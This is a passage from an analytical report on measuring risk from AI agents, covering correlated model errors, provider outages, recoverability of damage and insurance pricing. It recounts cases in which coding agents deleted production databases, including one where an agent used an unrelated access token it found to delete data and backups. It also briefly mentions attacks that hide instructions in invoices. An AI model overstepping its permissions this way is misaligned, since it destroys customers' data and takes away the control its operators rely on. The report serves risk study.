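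Later tests had similar results. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. But at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

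A correlation can be converted into a number of independent opinions. If *N* estimates have errors of similar size that correlate at *ρ*, their average is as accurate as that of

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1) × *ρ*)

independent estimates. When small language models made rough numerical estimates for *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), the errors of different models correlated at 0.59. Thirty estimates from different models were therefore worth about 1.65 independent ones, and no number of them could be worth more than 1.7. Repeated estimates from the same model correlated at 0.91, which sets a limit of 1.1. Using different models did help, but not by much.

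For right-or-wrong decisions, the chance that two agents are both wrong follows from their error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ and the correlation *ρ* between their errors:

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* √( *p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) )

In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) used this formula to study pairs of models that judged whether statements were true. They used a simple classifier to read each model's judgement from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered *ρ* from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. They conclude that the choice of family matters less than the models' accuracy.

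That conclusion may not carry over to agents that rarely err. The formula gives these numbers of joint mistakes per 10,000 invoices when both agents have the same error rate:

| Error rate of each agent | Independent errors | *ρ* = 0.26 | *ρ* = 0.36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 400 | 816 | 976 |
| 1% | 1 | 27 | 37 |

At an error rate of 20%, many joint mistakes are coincidences, so lowering *ρ* from 0.36 to 0.26 removes 16% of the total. At 1%, nearly all of them come from the correlation, and the same change removes 27%. More importantly, someone who assumed independence would expect one joint mistake at the lower error rate, but would get 37 if *ρ* were 0.36 and 27 if it were 0.26. The table's figures hold only if accurate agents have the same correlations as inaccurate ones, which is uncertain.

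### Why correlations between pairs are not enough

With three or more models, knowing exactly how often each model and each pair fails is not enough to work out how often all of them fail together. Suppose three models answer four questions and each gets two wrong. In the first case, all three miss the first question, and each misses a different one of the other three. In the second case, nobody misses the first question, and a different pair of models misses each of the others. Every pair shares exactly one mistake in both cases, so the correlations are identical. But all three models fail together on a quarter of the questions in the first case and on none in the second.

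Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured the difference with 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A single-factor model fitted to the correlations between pairs predicted 2.1%, and a version with a separate correlation for every pair predicted 2.3%. The gap was absent for two models and widened as Chen added more. One would expect this if a few problems cause every model to fail, much as Xu and colleagues' common fault affects every policy. A single-factor model of a large fleet may therefore understate the worst cases, even when fitted correctly to pairs.

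Some of the 17 may not be real failures. The best single model scored only 83.6%, and a wrong answer key or an overly strict marking program would make all 67 models appear to fail together. The form of the question also matters. Chen found that none of 130 multiple-choice science questions defeated every model, but when models answered 79 of them without seeing the options, all of them failed on 10. Reading an amount from an invoice is more like answering without options, so multiple-choice results may be a poor guide to how often the manufacturer's agents would fail together.

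### Market concentration and outages

*Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together* (Cueto, 2026) describes a November 2026 report by Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen. The report distinguishes *concentration*, where many organisations rely on one provider, from *correlation*, where separate systems fail alike because they share data, design or decision logic. It draws on 50 interviews, 36 of them with Zurich's own executives, so it shows what insurers worry about but does not measure how often such failures happen.

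Concentration is easier to measure. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of over 80% for the three largest model providers' share of deployments. As a rough illustration, suppose that in the insurance example three providers split 80% of the policies equally, many small providers split the rest, and each provider has an independent 1% chance of a serious fault. The standard deviation of the average loss falls from $9,940 to about $4,600. A fault at one large provider now costs an average of about $26,700 per policy instead of $100,000, but a year with such a fault is about three times as likely. If the providers' faults are correlated, the standard deviation falls by less.

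Outages are fairly common. *AIDA* (2026), a registry of AI outages, lists 8,189 incidents at 30 providers between January 2025 and October 2026. It counts 838 hours of developer-relevant disruption at Anthropic and 887 at OpenAI, each a little over 5% of the period. If the two companies' disruptions were unrelated, they would overlap for about 46 hours. A much longer overlap would suggest a shared cause, such as a common supplier or just heavy use at the same time of day.

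*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025), which examined incidents at Microsoft, found that infrastructure was the main cause of failures in language-model services. If two different models run on the same infrastructure and it fails, both go down, even if they never make the same mistake.

Counts of incidents and outage hours do not measure how much work stopped. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), a study of 156 serious incidents, notes that one incident can disrupt thousands of customer requests, but those requests could be anything from idle questions to payment runs. *AIDA* compares its outage hours with the activity of automated traders on two blockchains, including about 1.1 billion trades on one of them. Other industries with hourly records of completed work could make the same comparison. A count of what stopped does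 exist for the Zurich report's example of a shared dependency, which did not involve AI. A faulty security update disabled about 8.5 million devices in 2024.

### Spreading work across providers

When a provider goes down and its customers move to a backup, common exposure can rise as service is restored. Gupta (2026), in *Contingent Exposure Routing for Financial AI*, studies this for financial institutions that act on advice from several models. Gupta measures risk as the expected squared movement in asset prices caused by the models' errors. In the simplest case, where errors are independent and equal in size, this risk is proportional to the sum of the squares of the models' shares of the work.

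Suppose eight models each handle an eighth of the work. The risk, measured as the sum of their squared shares, is 8 × (1/8)² = 0.125. If four models fail and one of the remaining four takes over all their work, that model handles five-eighths and the other three keep an eighth each, so the risk rises to 0.4375. If the four remaining models split the displaced work evenly, the risk is 0.25, which is 43% lower. Every request gets an answer in both cases, so service availability records would look the same.

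The benefit shrinks quickly if the models make the same mistakes. With a correlation of 0.8 between their errors, the two figures become 0.89 and 0.85, a difference of only 4%. In the forecasting study, the correlation was 0.77.

Gupta also tested a more refined method on 60 simulated networks of 48 institutions and six models. It gives each surviving model as many institutions as an even split would, but accounts for how much each institution's trades move prices. When errors were independent, the method reduced risk by a further 6.6% if one model failed and 10.5% if two did. When errors had a correlation of 0.8, both reductions were below 1%.

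In a replay of 1,024 recorded answers from four OpenAI models, the reduction from spreading displaced work was 3.3%. Sending all of it to the most accurate remaining model raised the reduction to 4.5%, so spreading work is not always safer. The replay is weak evidence because all four models came from one company and almost never got the calculation right.

### What could be recorded

Each company could record the share of its work that depends on each provider, including providers further up the supply chain. It would need one set of shares for normal operation and a separate set for the failure of each provider, because Gupta's results show that shares in normal operation are a poor guide to concentration during an outage.

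A company can measure joint failure by testing models on old cases. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) defines joint failure as the chance that two models are both wrong when at least one is, and *error agreement* as the chance that they give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Suppose the manufacturer runs its current model and a possible backup on 1,000 paid invoices whose correct amounts it knows. One misreads 12 and the other 10, including 4 that both misread, and on 3 of those they give the same wrong amount. At least one model is wrong on 18 invoices, so the joint failure rate is 4/18, or 22%, and the error agreement is 3/4, or 75%. Comparing the two readings would catch errors on 15 of the 18 invoices and miss the 3 where the wrong amounts match. With more than two models, the company should also count the cases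 that all of them get wrong, because it cannot calculate that number from the figures for pairs.

The time needed to switch providers would give the halt formula the upper limit it lacks. If the company can move its work elsewhere, the exposure becomes

share of tasks × value of work per hour × the shorter of the outage and the time to switch

All of the manufacturer's invoices depend on the hosted model, and an hour of processing is worth $500. If switching to a backup takes two hours, an outage costs at most $1,000, however long it lasts. This holds only if the backup works and has enough capacity for the extra load. The Zurich report recommends that companies test whether they can switch, but a test by one company when demand is low would not show whether the backup could serve all the failed provider's customers at once.

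## Recovery and expected loss: detection, repair and irreversible damage

A's creditors in the three-bank example recovered 70% of what A owed them by sharing what it had left. An agent has no assets to share out, so Nagaraj and Lee replace the recovery rate with *recoverability*:

recoverability = probability of detecting the harm in time × probability of repairing it once detected

The unrecovered share, 1 − recoverability, takes the place of loss given default. Suppose the manufacturer's bookkeeper spots 80% of overpayments while the supplier can still return the money, and suppliers return 75% of those. Recoverability is then 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, and an overpayment of $10,800 costs the manufacturer 0.4 × $10,800 = $4,320 on average.

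A recovery rate is a share, whereas recoverability is a probability, and confusing them can greatly distort estimates of loss in a network. B, for example, was certain to get back 70% of its 60, and passed on a loss of only 3 to C. If B instead had a 70% chance of getting back the full 60 and a 30% chance of getting nothing, its average shortfall would still be 18. But when it got nothing, it would have only its own 5 to pay a debt of 50, and C would lose 45. C's average loss through B would be 0.3 × 45 = 13.5 instead of 3. A model that replaces an all-or-nothing repair with its average can therefore understate losses further along the network when a party on the way can absorb a limited amount.

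### What PocketOS could and could not restore

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database that those firms were using. The founder, Crane, described the incident the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in a test copy of the system when it had a problem with its login details. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. PocketOS had created the token for managing web addresses and did not know that it could also delete data. The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the backups, which Railway kept in the same volume.

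| Day | What PocketOS had |
|---|---|
| Friday | No database, and no usable backup newer than three months |
| Saturday | The three-month-old backup, plus bookings that people rebuilt by hand from payment records, calendars and emails |
| Sunday | The full database, from a separate backup at Railway |

On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars and the rental firms had no record of who they were. If a firm had used PocketOS at a steady rate for five years, the old backup held 95% of its history. The missing 5% probably included most of that day's bookings, so even the 95% could be of little use that Saturday. A firm that had joined two months earlier got nothing back. A's creditors all received 70%, whereas here the recovery rate ranged from 0% to 95% depending on when a firm signed up.

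Railway then restored the data within 30 minutes of its chief executive contacting Crane, according to Leib's *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (2026). In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that the company keeps off-site copies of every customer's data in case of fires or hardware failures, but that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable. Abdelwahab also writes that PocketOS got all its data back, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the restoration as apparently complete.

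PocketOS recovered about 100% of the data, but only after Crane had spent all of Saturday helping customers rebuild their bookings. Before the recovery, Crane expected the billing records to take weeks to sort out; the recovery presumably shortened that work. None of these accounts includes an estimate of what the disruption cost.

The case also shows how hard it is to estimate recoverability from public records. The summary of *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in the OECD's international monitor of AI incidents, lists a 30-hour outage and "significant data loss" but does not mention any recovery. Four months later, *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (Salangsang, 2026) still described the backups as lost. A recovery rate calculated from these two sources would count PocketOS as a heavy permanent loss.

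The provider's own statements were no better guide to whether deleted data could be recovered. Eleven days before the PocketOS incident, another Railway customer lost a volume and asked on the company's support forum, in the thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), whether any copy survived. A Railway employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent. It's unclear whether the off-site copies could have restored that volume too. If they could, the probability of repair depended partly on how hard the provider looked, and Crane's post, which had 6.8 million views within days, may have prompted Railway to look harder for PocketOS's data.

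Recovery was less complete in other cases. In July 2026, Antipov reported in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame") that Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a live system for a test system, and that backups saved only part of the data. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes the loss of months of editing work. Full, partial and no recovery are all possible, but news stories can't show how common each one is, because a deletion that somebody undoes within five minutes rarely makes the news.

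### Deadlines and delays

The phrase "in time" in the definition of recoverability needs a specific deadline. After the PocketOS incident, Railway made all deletions through its API reversible for 48 hours, as deletions through its website already were. The probability of detecting a deletion in time is now the probability of noticing it within 48 hours. If an agent deletes a volume at 6 p.m. on a Friday and nobody notices until 9 a.m. on Monday, the deletion is detected after 63 hours, which is after the 48-hour limit.

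How much data can be recovered also depends on the type of backup. According to Railway's documentation, an ordinary backup restores a database to a fixed snapshot, while point-in-time recovery can restore it to any moment within a stored period. If snapshots are taken every midnight and data is deleted at 3 p.m., the latest snapshot will be missing fifteen hours of entries, almost all of which point-in-time recovery could restore.

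Neither type works well for silent failures. Suppose the reading agent saved a wrong account number in the supplier database three weeks ago. Restoring the database to its state before the mistake would also remove three weeks of correct entries, so somebody has to find and fix the wrong number instead. Backups make deletions much easier to reverse, but they do little for a mistake nobody can locate.

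Recoverability says nothing about how long the repair takes. An outage nearly always ends with the service running again, so its recoverability is close to 1, and the definition would put the loss close to zero. A fuller account of the loss from one incident is

loss = value never restored + cost per hour × hours until restored + cost of the repair work

Nearly all of PocketOS's loss came from the delay and the repair work, and almost none came from data that was never restored. Slow detection was not the problem, because Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes of discovering the deletion. The last step of the repair took half an hour, but the data did not come back until the Sunday.

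Banks have a similar problem. If a borrower owes 60 and repays all of it two years late, the recovery rate is 100% if the delay is ignored. At an interest rate of 5%, however, that payment was worth about 54.4 on the due date, so the economic loss, which the Basel rules measure, is about 9%.

A delay can also cause further defaults. In the three-bank example, B used the 42 it received from A to pay C. If that 42 had arrived a year late, B would have had only 5 to pay C on the due date. Eisenberg and Noe's clearing model avoids this problem because every bank settles at the same time. The rental firms could not wait for Railway and lost their Saturday records, even though the data came back on Sunday. A contagion model for agents would need to include the time of recovery as well as the amount, unless all repairs finish before anyone downstream needs the output.

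### The expected-harm identity

With recoverability defined, Nagaraj and Lee's version of the credit-loss identity can be written out in full:

expected harm = probability of a harmful action × severity × reach

severity = magnitude × (1 − recoverability)

The probability covers a whole run and comes from the per-step failure rate. Suppose the payment agent has a 1% chance in a given month of damaging the supplier database. It can reach 4,000 records, replacing a damaged record costs $10, and recoverability is 0.8. The expected harm for the month is

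0.01 × $10 × (1 − 0.8) × 4,000 = $80

The $10 has to be the damage per record. Entering the damage to the whole database, $40,000, as the magnitude and then multiplying by 4,000 records would count the reach twice. Nagaraj and Lee avoid this in their simulation by measuring magnitude in dollars and treating reach as a multiplier, which is 1 in a normal run.

The identity also assumes that every record within reach is damaged. An agent that can reach 4,000 records might delete ten of them. Unless the reach or the magnitude allows for this, the result will be a worst case for each harmful action instead of an average.

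### Checks before and after the action

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, divide the loss differently:

expected loss = probability of failure × probability that the failure causes harm × severity of the harm

The middle term depends on the level of automation, which runs from 0 to 1. Srivastava and Sah show that, if every faulty output that takes effect does harm, this term equals the probability that nobody stops a faulty output before it takes effect. In that case, a company can influence the term directly, for example by requiring a person's approval or installing a switch that halts the system.

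The two decompositions put the same safeguards in different places:

| What limits the loss | Term in Nagaraj and Lee | Term in Srivastava and Sah |
|---|---|---|
| The agent makes fewer mistakes | Probability of a harmful action | Probability of failure |
| A check stops the mistake before it takes effect | Probability of a harmful action | Probability that the failure causes harm |
| Somebody repairs the damage | Recoverability, within severity | Severity |
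| The agent can affect less | Reach | Severity |

Srivastava and Sah's version is better for deciding how much checking to do before an agent acts, and Nagaraj and Lee's for deciding what to spend on backups and permissions. The two can be combined. Suppose the reading agent misreads one invoice in a thousand, 40% of the misread invoices get past the approving agent, each of those leads to an overpayment of $10,800, and recoverability is 0.75. The expected loss per invoice is

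0.001 × 0.4 × $10,800 × 0.25 = $1.08

Each check must be counted only once. The approving agent acts before the payment, so it belongs in the 0.4. The bookkeeper who later asks the supplier for the money back belongs in the 0.25.

Srivastava and Sah illustrate their formula with a lender that decides 1,000 credit applications a month. They assume that 3% of decisions involve a failure and that harm costs $50,000 on average. With high automation, 85% of failures cause harm, and the expected loss is 0.03 × 0.85 × $50,000 = $1,275 per decision. With human review, 15% of failures cause harm, and the expected loss falls to $225. Review therefore saves about $1.05 million a month, against $100,000 for the reviewers. The inputs are all assumed, so the example shows how to use the formula but is not evidence that review saves ten times what it costs.

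Their second example is Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after faulty software began placing orders. Srivastava and Sah put the probability of harm at 0.9 and the severity at $500 million, then solve for the probability of failure and get 0.98 per software release. This misuses the formula, which gives an average loss over many releases. That average can't be estimated from a single loss, and if the probability of failure had been 0.98, most releases would have caused a similar loss.

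The case is more useful as an example of delay. Knight lost nearly $10 million a minute. At a steady rate, stopping the software after five minutes would have limited the loss to about $49 million. A probability of detection doesn't capture that saving if it covers only whether a failure is detected, and not when.

### When everything gets worse at once

In both formulas, multiplying the averages of the factors gives the right answer only when the factors vary independently. Suppose that an error has a 1% chance of happening and costs $100 on a good day, and has a 2% chance and costs $200 on a bad day. If good and bad days are equally common, the expected loss is the average of $1 and $4, or $2.50. Multiplying the average probability by the average cost gives 1.5% × $150 = $2.25. The true figure is 11% higher than this product, and it would be 33% higher if a third factor also doubled on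 bad days.

Srivastava and Sah assume that automation does not change the probability of failure, but accept that this may be wrong. They suggest that high automation at Knight Capital may have discouraged careful testing, making failures more likely and harder to stop.

Nagaraj and Lee build their model around this kind of dependence. Lenders call it *wrong-way risk* when they have most at stake with a borrower just as the borrower becomes more likely to default. An attack on an agent can raise the probability of a harmful action, extend the agent's reach by getting it more permissions, and lower recoverability by deleting logs or moving stolen money before anyone reacts.

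Attacks hit 3% of the 500,000 runs in their simulation. For ordinary financial harm, these are the assumed values:

| | Normal run | Run under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of at least one harmful action | 4.7% | 91% |
| Recoverability | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Reach multiplier | 1 | 2.5 |

For harm of the same magnitude, the identity gives an expected harm of 0.047 × 0.15 × 1 = 0.007 for a normal run and 0.91 × 0.75 × 2.5 = 1.7 for a run under attack. Expected harm is about 240 times as large under attack, although no factor increases more than about 19-fold.

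Multiplying the averages gives an expected financial loss of $838 per run. The average over the simulated runs is $1,775, more than twice as much. Nearly all (98%) of the worst 1% of runs were under attack. Those worst runs lost about $166,000 each on average, which accounts for about $1,660 of the $1,775. The other 99% contributed only about $115, so a company that estimated its losses from ordinary runs alone would miss nearly all of the expected loss.

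The factor of two depends on these illustrative values. It would be smaller if attacks affected recoverability less, and could be much larger if attacks were rarer but more severe. The direction of the error is more reliable, because anything that worsens several factors together pushes the true average above the product.

At PocketOS, this happened without an attacker. The same access token let the agent reach the live system from a test job, delete a volume and remove the nearest backups. Those backups were stored in the same volume, so deleting it was certain to delete them too. A risk estimate that multiplied a small chance of deletion by a small chance of backup failure would therefore have been too low.

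### Damage that nobody can undo

Some harm has a recoverability of zero. Nobody can call back customer records that an agent has sent to a stranger, and some payments are final. Nagaraj and Lee include such payments in their simulation, with a median size of $80,000, and make them much more likely under attack. Better backups and faster refunds don't change the probability of these payments. That follows from setting recoverability to zero, so it is an assumption rather than a finding, but it is reasonable for payments that can't be reversed. A company can still hold a reserve to compensate the victims of irreversible harm.

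In the simulation, reviewing the agent's riskiest actions before it takes them reduces the probability of an irreversible transfer to about 0.00066 per run. More review can't reduce it further, because reviewers miss some harmful actions. At that rate, a million runs a year would produce about 660 irreversible transfers. To eliminate them, the company has to make the action impossible, for instance by giving the agent an account that can pay only approved suppliers.

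It isn't always obvious which actions are irreversible. Before April 2026, Railway's documentation described deleting a volume through the API as permanent, and the PocketOS agent called its action irreversible when Crane questioned it. Both were wrong, because there was a copy that the customer did not know about. A risk estimate should probably set recoverability to zero until somebody has tested the restoration, since a backup is of little use if nobody can find it when it is needed.

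### A network of four agents

A small example brings adoption, loss and recoverability together. Agent A makes an error. B reads A's output and adopts the error with probability 0.5, and C does so with probability 0.8. D reads both B and C, and adopts an error from either with probability 0.5. If these events are independent, the error reaches D through B with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and through C with probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40. D therefore adopts it with probability

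1 − (1 − 0.25) × (1 − 0.40) = 0.55

Each agent that adopts the error causes its own loss, and each loss has its own recoverability:

| Agent | Probability of adopting | Loss | Recoverability | Expected loss without recovery | Expected loss with recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.50 | $1,000 | 0.6 | $500 | $200.00 |
| C | 0.80 | $200 | 0.9 | $160 | $16.00 |
| D | 0.55 | $300 | 0.5 | $165 | $82.50 |
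| Total | | | | $825 | $298.50 |

One error by A costs $298.50 on average, or $825 if nobody recovers anything. C is the agent most likely to adopt the error but adds the least to the cost, because its losses are small and easy to reverse.

The table assumes that repairs come after D has read the outputs of B and C. If people detected and corrected those outputs before D read them, an uncorrected error would reach D through B with probability 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.10, and through C with probability 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.04. The probability that D adopts the error would fall from 0.55 to about 0.14, and the total cost would fall from $298.50 to $236.40. The repair rates are the same in both cases, so the whole saving comes from repairing earlier.

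Now suppose that conditions are calm 97% of the time, when A makes an error in 1% of runs and recoverability is as in the table. The other 3% of the time the system is under attack. A then makes an error in 60% of runs, and nobody recovers anything. The expected loss per run is

0.97 × 0.01 × $298.50 + 0.03 × 0.60 × $825 = $2.90 + $14.85 = $17.75

Attacks account for 84% of the total. Someone who worked with averages would calculate an error rate of 0.97 × 0.01 + 0.03 × 0.60 = 2.77% and a cost per error of 0.97 × $298.50 + 0.03 × $825 = $314.30. Their product is $8.71, less than half the true figure. With two states, the gap has a simple formula:

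gap = 0.97 × 0.03 × (0.60 − 0.01) × ($825 − $298.50) = $9.04

If either the error rate or the cost per error were the same in both states, one of the brackets would be zero and multiplying the averages would give the right answer. The expected losses in the four possible cases show how much of the total comes from the combination:

| | Recoverability unchanged under attack | No recovery under attack |
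|---|---|---|
| Error rate stays at 1% | $2.99 | $3.14 |
| Error rate rises to 60% under attack | $8.27 | $17.75 |

Losing all recovery during attacks adds 15 cents to the expected loss if errors stay rare, but $9.48 if errors become common at the same time. The estimated value of better backups would therefore depend heavily on the error rate during attacks.

The company can use an average correctly if it averages the cost over errors instead of over time. The $314.30 is an average over time, so it gives attacks a weight of only 3%, although 65% of A's errors happen during attacks. Averaged over errors, the cost is $640.61 per error, and 2.77% of that is $17.75. Bank rules take the same approach to loss given default. A bank that makes its own estimates must average over defaults, so that years with many defaults count for more, and must use a higher figure if losses are worse in a downturn.

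For agents, this means recording the whole net loss from each incident, because averaging magnitude, reach and recoverability separately would bring back the original problem. The records also have to cover enough bad periods. If the company had collected them in a quiet period, with only 0.25% of agents under attack as in Nagaraj and Lee's model, even the correct method would put the expected loss in this example at about $4.20 per run, roughly a quarter of the long-run figure.

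## Loss in money: insurance claims and bank balance sheets

The dollar amounts in the four-agent example were given, but for real agents somebody has to put a price on the harm. An insurer does this when it decides what to pay on a claim. A model of the banking system does it when it calculates the loan losses that a faulty AI service causes. If an agent itself holds deposits or shares, the loss is already in money.

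### Scoring an agent's work from its log

Xu and colleagues, who derived the variance result for insurers, price agent risk with a method they call *trace-economic underwriting*. Underwriting means deciding which risks to insure and at what price. They argue that an insurer can't price a model as a product, since the same model may be harmless in a test environment but ruinous in a payments department. They instead price an *episode*, which combines one customer, one task and one trace (the log of the agent's tool calls and messages). The record of an episode also includes the value of the task, the value of the assets at risk, the cost of a review and the expected claim.

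Each action in the trace gets a score:

*r* = α × ( *w*₁ σ(β) + *w*₂ γ + *w*₃ δ + *w*₄ ε )

Here α is how irreversible the action is, β its blast radius, γ the uncertainty about it, δ its timing within the run, and ε how clearly the log would show that the agent caused any harm. The function σ maps its input to a value between 0 and 1. The weights depend on the type of work. Attribution (ε) has a weight of 0.50 in financial tasks but 0.25 in coding, where blast radius has the largest weight.

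Because α multiplies everything else, a fully reversible action scores zero. The default values of α are 0 for reading, 0.10 for editing a file under version control, 0.80 for sending an email, 0.90 for a completed payment and 1 for a permanent deletion.

In one worked example, a coding agent fixes the way a program reads dates and then converts a live database to the new format. Eight of its ten actions change nothing and score zero. The edit to the program scores 0.08, and the database conversion scores

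0.90 × (0.35 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.40 + 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.90) = 0.62

The risk of the whole trace, *R*, is 60% of the average score plus 40% of the average of the worst scores, or 0.6 × 0.07 + 0.4 × 0.62 = 0.29. The formula σ(6*R* − 3) converts this into a 22% chance of failure. With $29,200 at stake, the expected loss is about $6,450.

This calculation counts only the single worst action. Elsewhere, Xu and colleagues define the second part of *R* as the average of the worst 20% of actions, which for ten actions means the worst two. That average is 0.35, so *R* falls to 0.18 and the chance of failure to about 13%. In the example, the agent must stop for a check if the chance exceeds 15%, so the choice of definition determines whether the database conversion is checked before it runs.

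### From a score to a claim

The scores have no unit. Money enters with the severity *S*, the size of the loss if the agent fails. The expected claim is then

*p* × *v* × (1 − *ρ*) × average of min( max( *S* − *D* , 0 ) , *C* )

where *p* is the probability of a claim and *v* is a discount for harm that is hard to attribute to the agent. *D* is the deductible, the first part of any loss, which the customer always bears. *C* is the most the insurer will pay, and *ρ* is the share of the remainder that the customer keeps.

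Suppose the manufacturer has a deductible of $2,000, a limit of $500,000 and a retained share of 20%, and the log is clear enough for a *v* of 0.9. The misread invoice that cost $10,800 produces a claim of

0.9 × 0.8 × ($10,800 − $2,000) = $6,336

In the earlier calculation, 4 invoices in 10,000 led to such an overpayment. The expected claim is therefore $2.53 per invoice, compared with an expected loss of $4.32 before any recovery.

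An established insurer would estimate *S* from claims it had already paid. Agents have no such claims history, so Xu and colleagues wrote rules that assign a severity to each type of work and customer. Their average loss after a failure is $501,000 for financial work, $24,300 for coding, $13,400 for web and support tasks and $4,100 for documents. To check the scale, they collected 31 public events, from an $812 ruling against Air Canada over a chatbot's wrong answer about fares to the $2.3 billion that Change Healthcare projected after a cyberattack. Most of these events did not involve AI agents.

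This table of severities converts harm into money, and every dollar figure that follows depends on it. Its advantage over asking an AI model to judge each loss is that anyone can read the rules, dispute a number and replace it.

### What the pricing test measured

Xu and colleagues simulated 25,000 episodes and compared prices with the expected losses built into the simulation. A single price for everyone who used the same product was wrong by $17,700 on average, while a price based on the full episode was wrong by $569.

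Much of this improvement probably comes from knowing what the agent is for, not from reading its log. With the paper's default failure rates and severities, the flat price that covers expected losses is $19,900 if the four types of work are equally common.

| Type of work | Failure rate | Average loss after a failure | Expected loss per episode | Overcharge at the flat price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
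| Financial | 15% | $501,000 | $75,150 | −$55,200 |
| Coding | 12% | $24,300 | $2,920 | $17,000 |
| Web and support | 10% | $13,400 | $1,340 | $18,600 |
| Documents | 7% | $4,100 | $290 | $19,600 |

The last column matches the unfair subsidies that Xu and colleagues report, in which low-risk customers overpay by $17,000 to $20,000 and financial customers underpay by up to $55,000. An insurer could remove most of these subsidies by asking one question on the application form. In Xu and colleagues' test, a price based only on customer and task did better than the flat price, and a price based on the full episode did better still.

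The simulation also made the log unusually informative. It drew a hidden failure probability for each episode, then used it both to set the expected loss and, with some noise added, to generate the agent's actions. The score computed from the log had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the hidden probability. On 5,000 real coding runs, the score did much worse. Given one failed run and one successful run, it rated the failed one as riskier 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 68% for a trained neural network.

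### What the auditors accepted

For the audit, a second expert reviewed 300 real coding episodes with suggested labels and left the labels unchanged in 295. This is a weaker test than labelling the episodes from scratch, since people tend to agree with an answer they can see. The audit also recorded whether the reasoning behind each loss held up, with a plain yes for 53.7% of the episodes and "partial" for some or all of the rest. Xu and colleagues say that the audit supports the labels but not the size of the losses. For example, an expert can agree that converting a live database is high-risk without knowing whether a botched conversion costs $3,000 or $30,000.

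Errors in the severity table probably affect comparisons between policies less than they affect the dollar amounts. On 1,000 real coding runs, Xu and colleagues tested a rule that stops an action for review when the expected saving exceeds the cost of the review. It reduced the average loss in the worst 5% of episodes by 72%, to $3,069, and interrupted 18.8% of episodes. A cruder rule that stopped every deletion, database action and payment interrupted 25.7% of episodes and reduced that average only to $5,018. Better pricing alone didn't reduce the worst losses, because a premium only changes who pays for them.

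### Harm that never becomes a claim

Claims leave out very small and very large losses. If ten misread invoices cost the manufacturer $1,000 each and count as separate incidents, they produce no claim, because each loss is below the $2,000 deductible. If one mistake costs $10,000, the insurer considers the $8,000 above the deductible.

The limit matters more for financial work. In the severity table, half of the losses are below about $163,000, but a few very large ones pull the average up to $501,000. With a deductible of $2,000 and a limit of $500,000, the insurer would pay only about 45% of the average loss. The customer bears the rest, most of which comes from the rare, very large losses that matter most in a study of contagion. Anyone estimating the losses that agents cause from paid claims would have to add the customer's share back.

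Claims also understate harm that is difficult to trace. If a wrong cash forecast leads the finance director to borrow too much, Xu and colleagues would discount the claim because a person made the final decision. They give reading data a score of zero, even though an agent that reads confidential records into another company's hosted model may already have exposed them. This gap could be large, since 93% of the 10,037 public cyber incidents they sorted by type of loss involved exposure of private or secret data.

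Their proposed contract excludes attacks by third parties, such as instructions hidden in an invoice, unless the customer followed agreed checks and the contract covers the remaining risk. They put the saving from this exclusion at 8% of claim costs. In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation, however, about nine-tenths of the expected loss came from runs under attack. Both numbers are essentially assumptions, but if the second is closer to the truth, a policy with this exclusion would cover very little of the loss agents cause.

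### What insurers cover now

Xu and colleagues write that existing cyber and software policies mainly cover data breaches, outages and professional errors, and were not written for an agent that carries out a wrong action with valid permission. The misread invoice fits none of these categories well, because nobody broke in, nothing stopped working, and no professional advised the manufacturer.

Legal studies distinguish affirmative cover, where a policy names AI losses, from silent exposure, where it neither names nor excludes them. A business with a silent policy may not learn whether its losses are covered until it makes a claim. AI providers often add to the uncertainty by refusing liability for consequential damages, the losses that follow from a fault in the product. Some promise to protect customers in narrower cases, as Microsoft has since 2023 for intellectual-property claims.

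Xu and colleagues propose further conditions for future policies. A customer would have to disclose what the agent does, how much autonomy it has and how large its transactions can be. The cover could become void if the agent moved from general coding into medical or financial decisions without the insurer's agreement, and a major new version of the model would require a new assessment. These conditions make claims more predictable by narrowing what counts as a claim. They also limit insurance to agents with a defined job, since insurers have no comparable past cases from which to price cover for a general-purpose agent.

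### The insurer as part of the network

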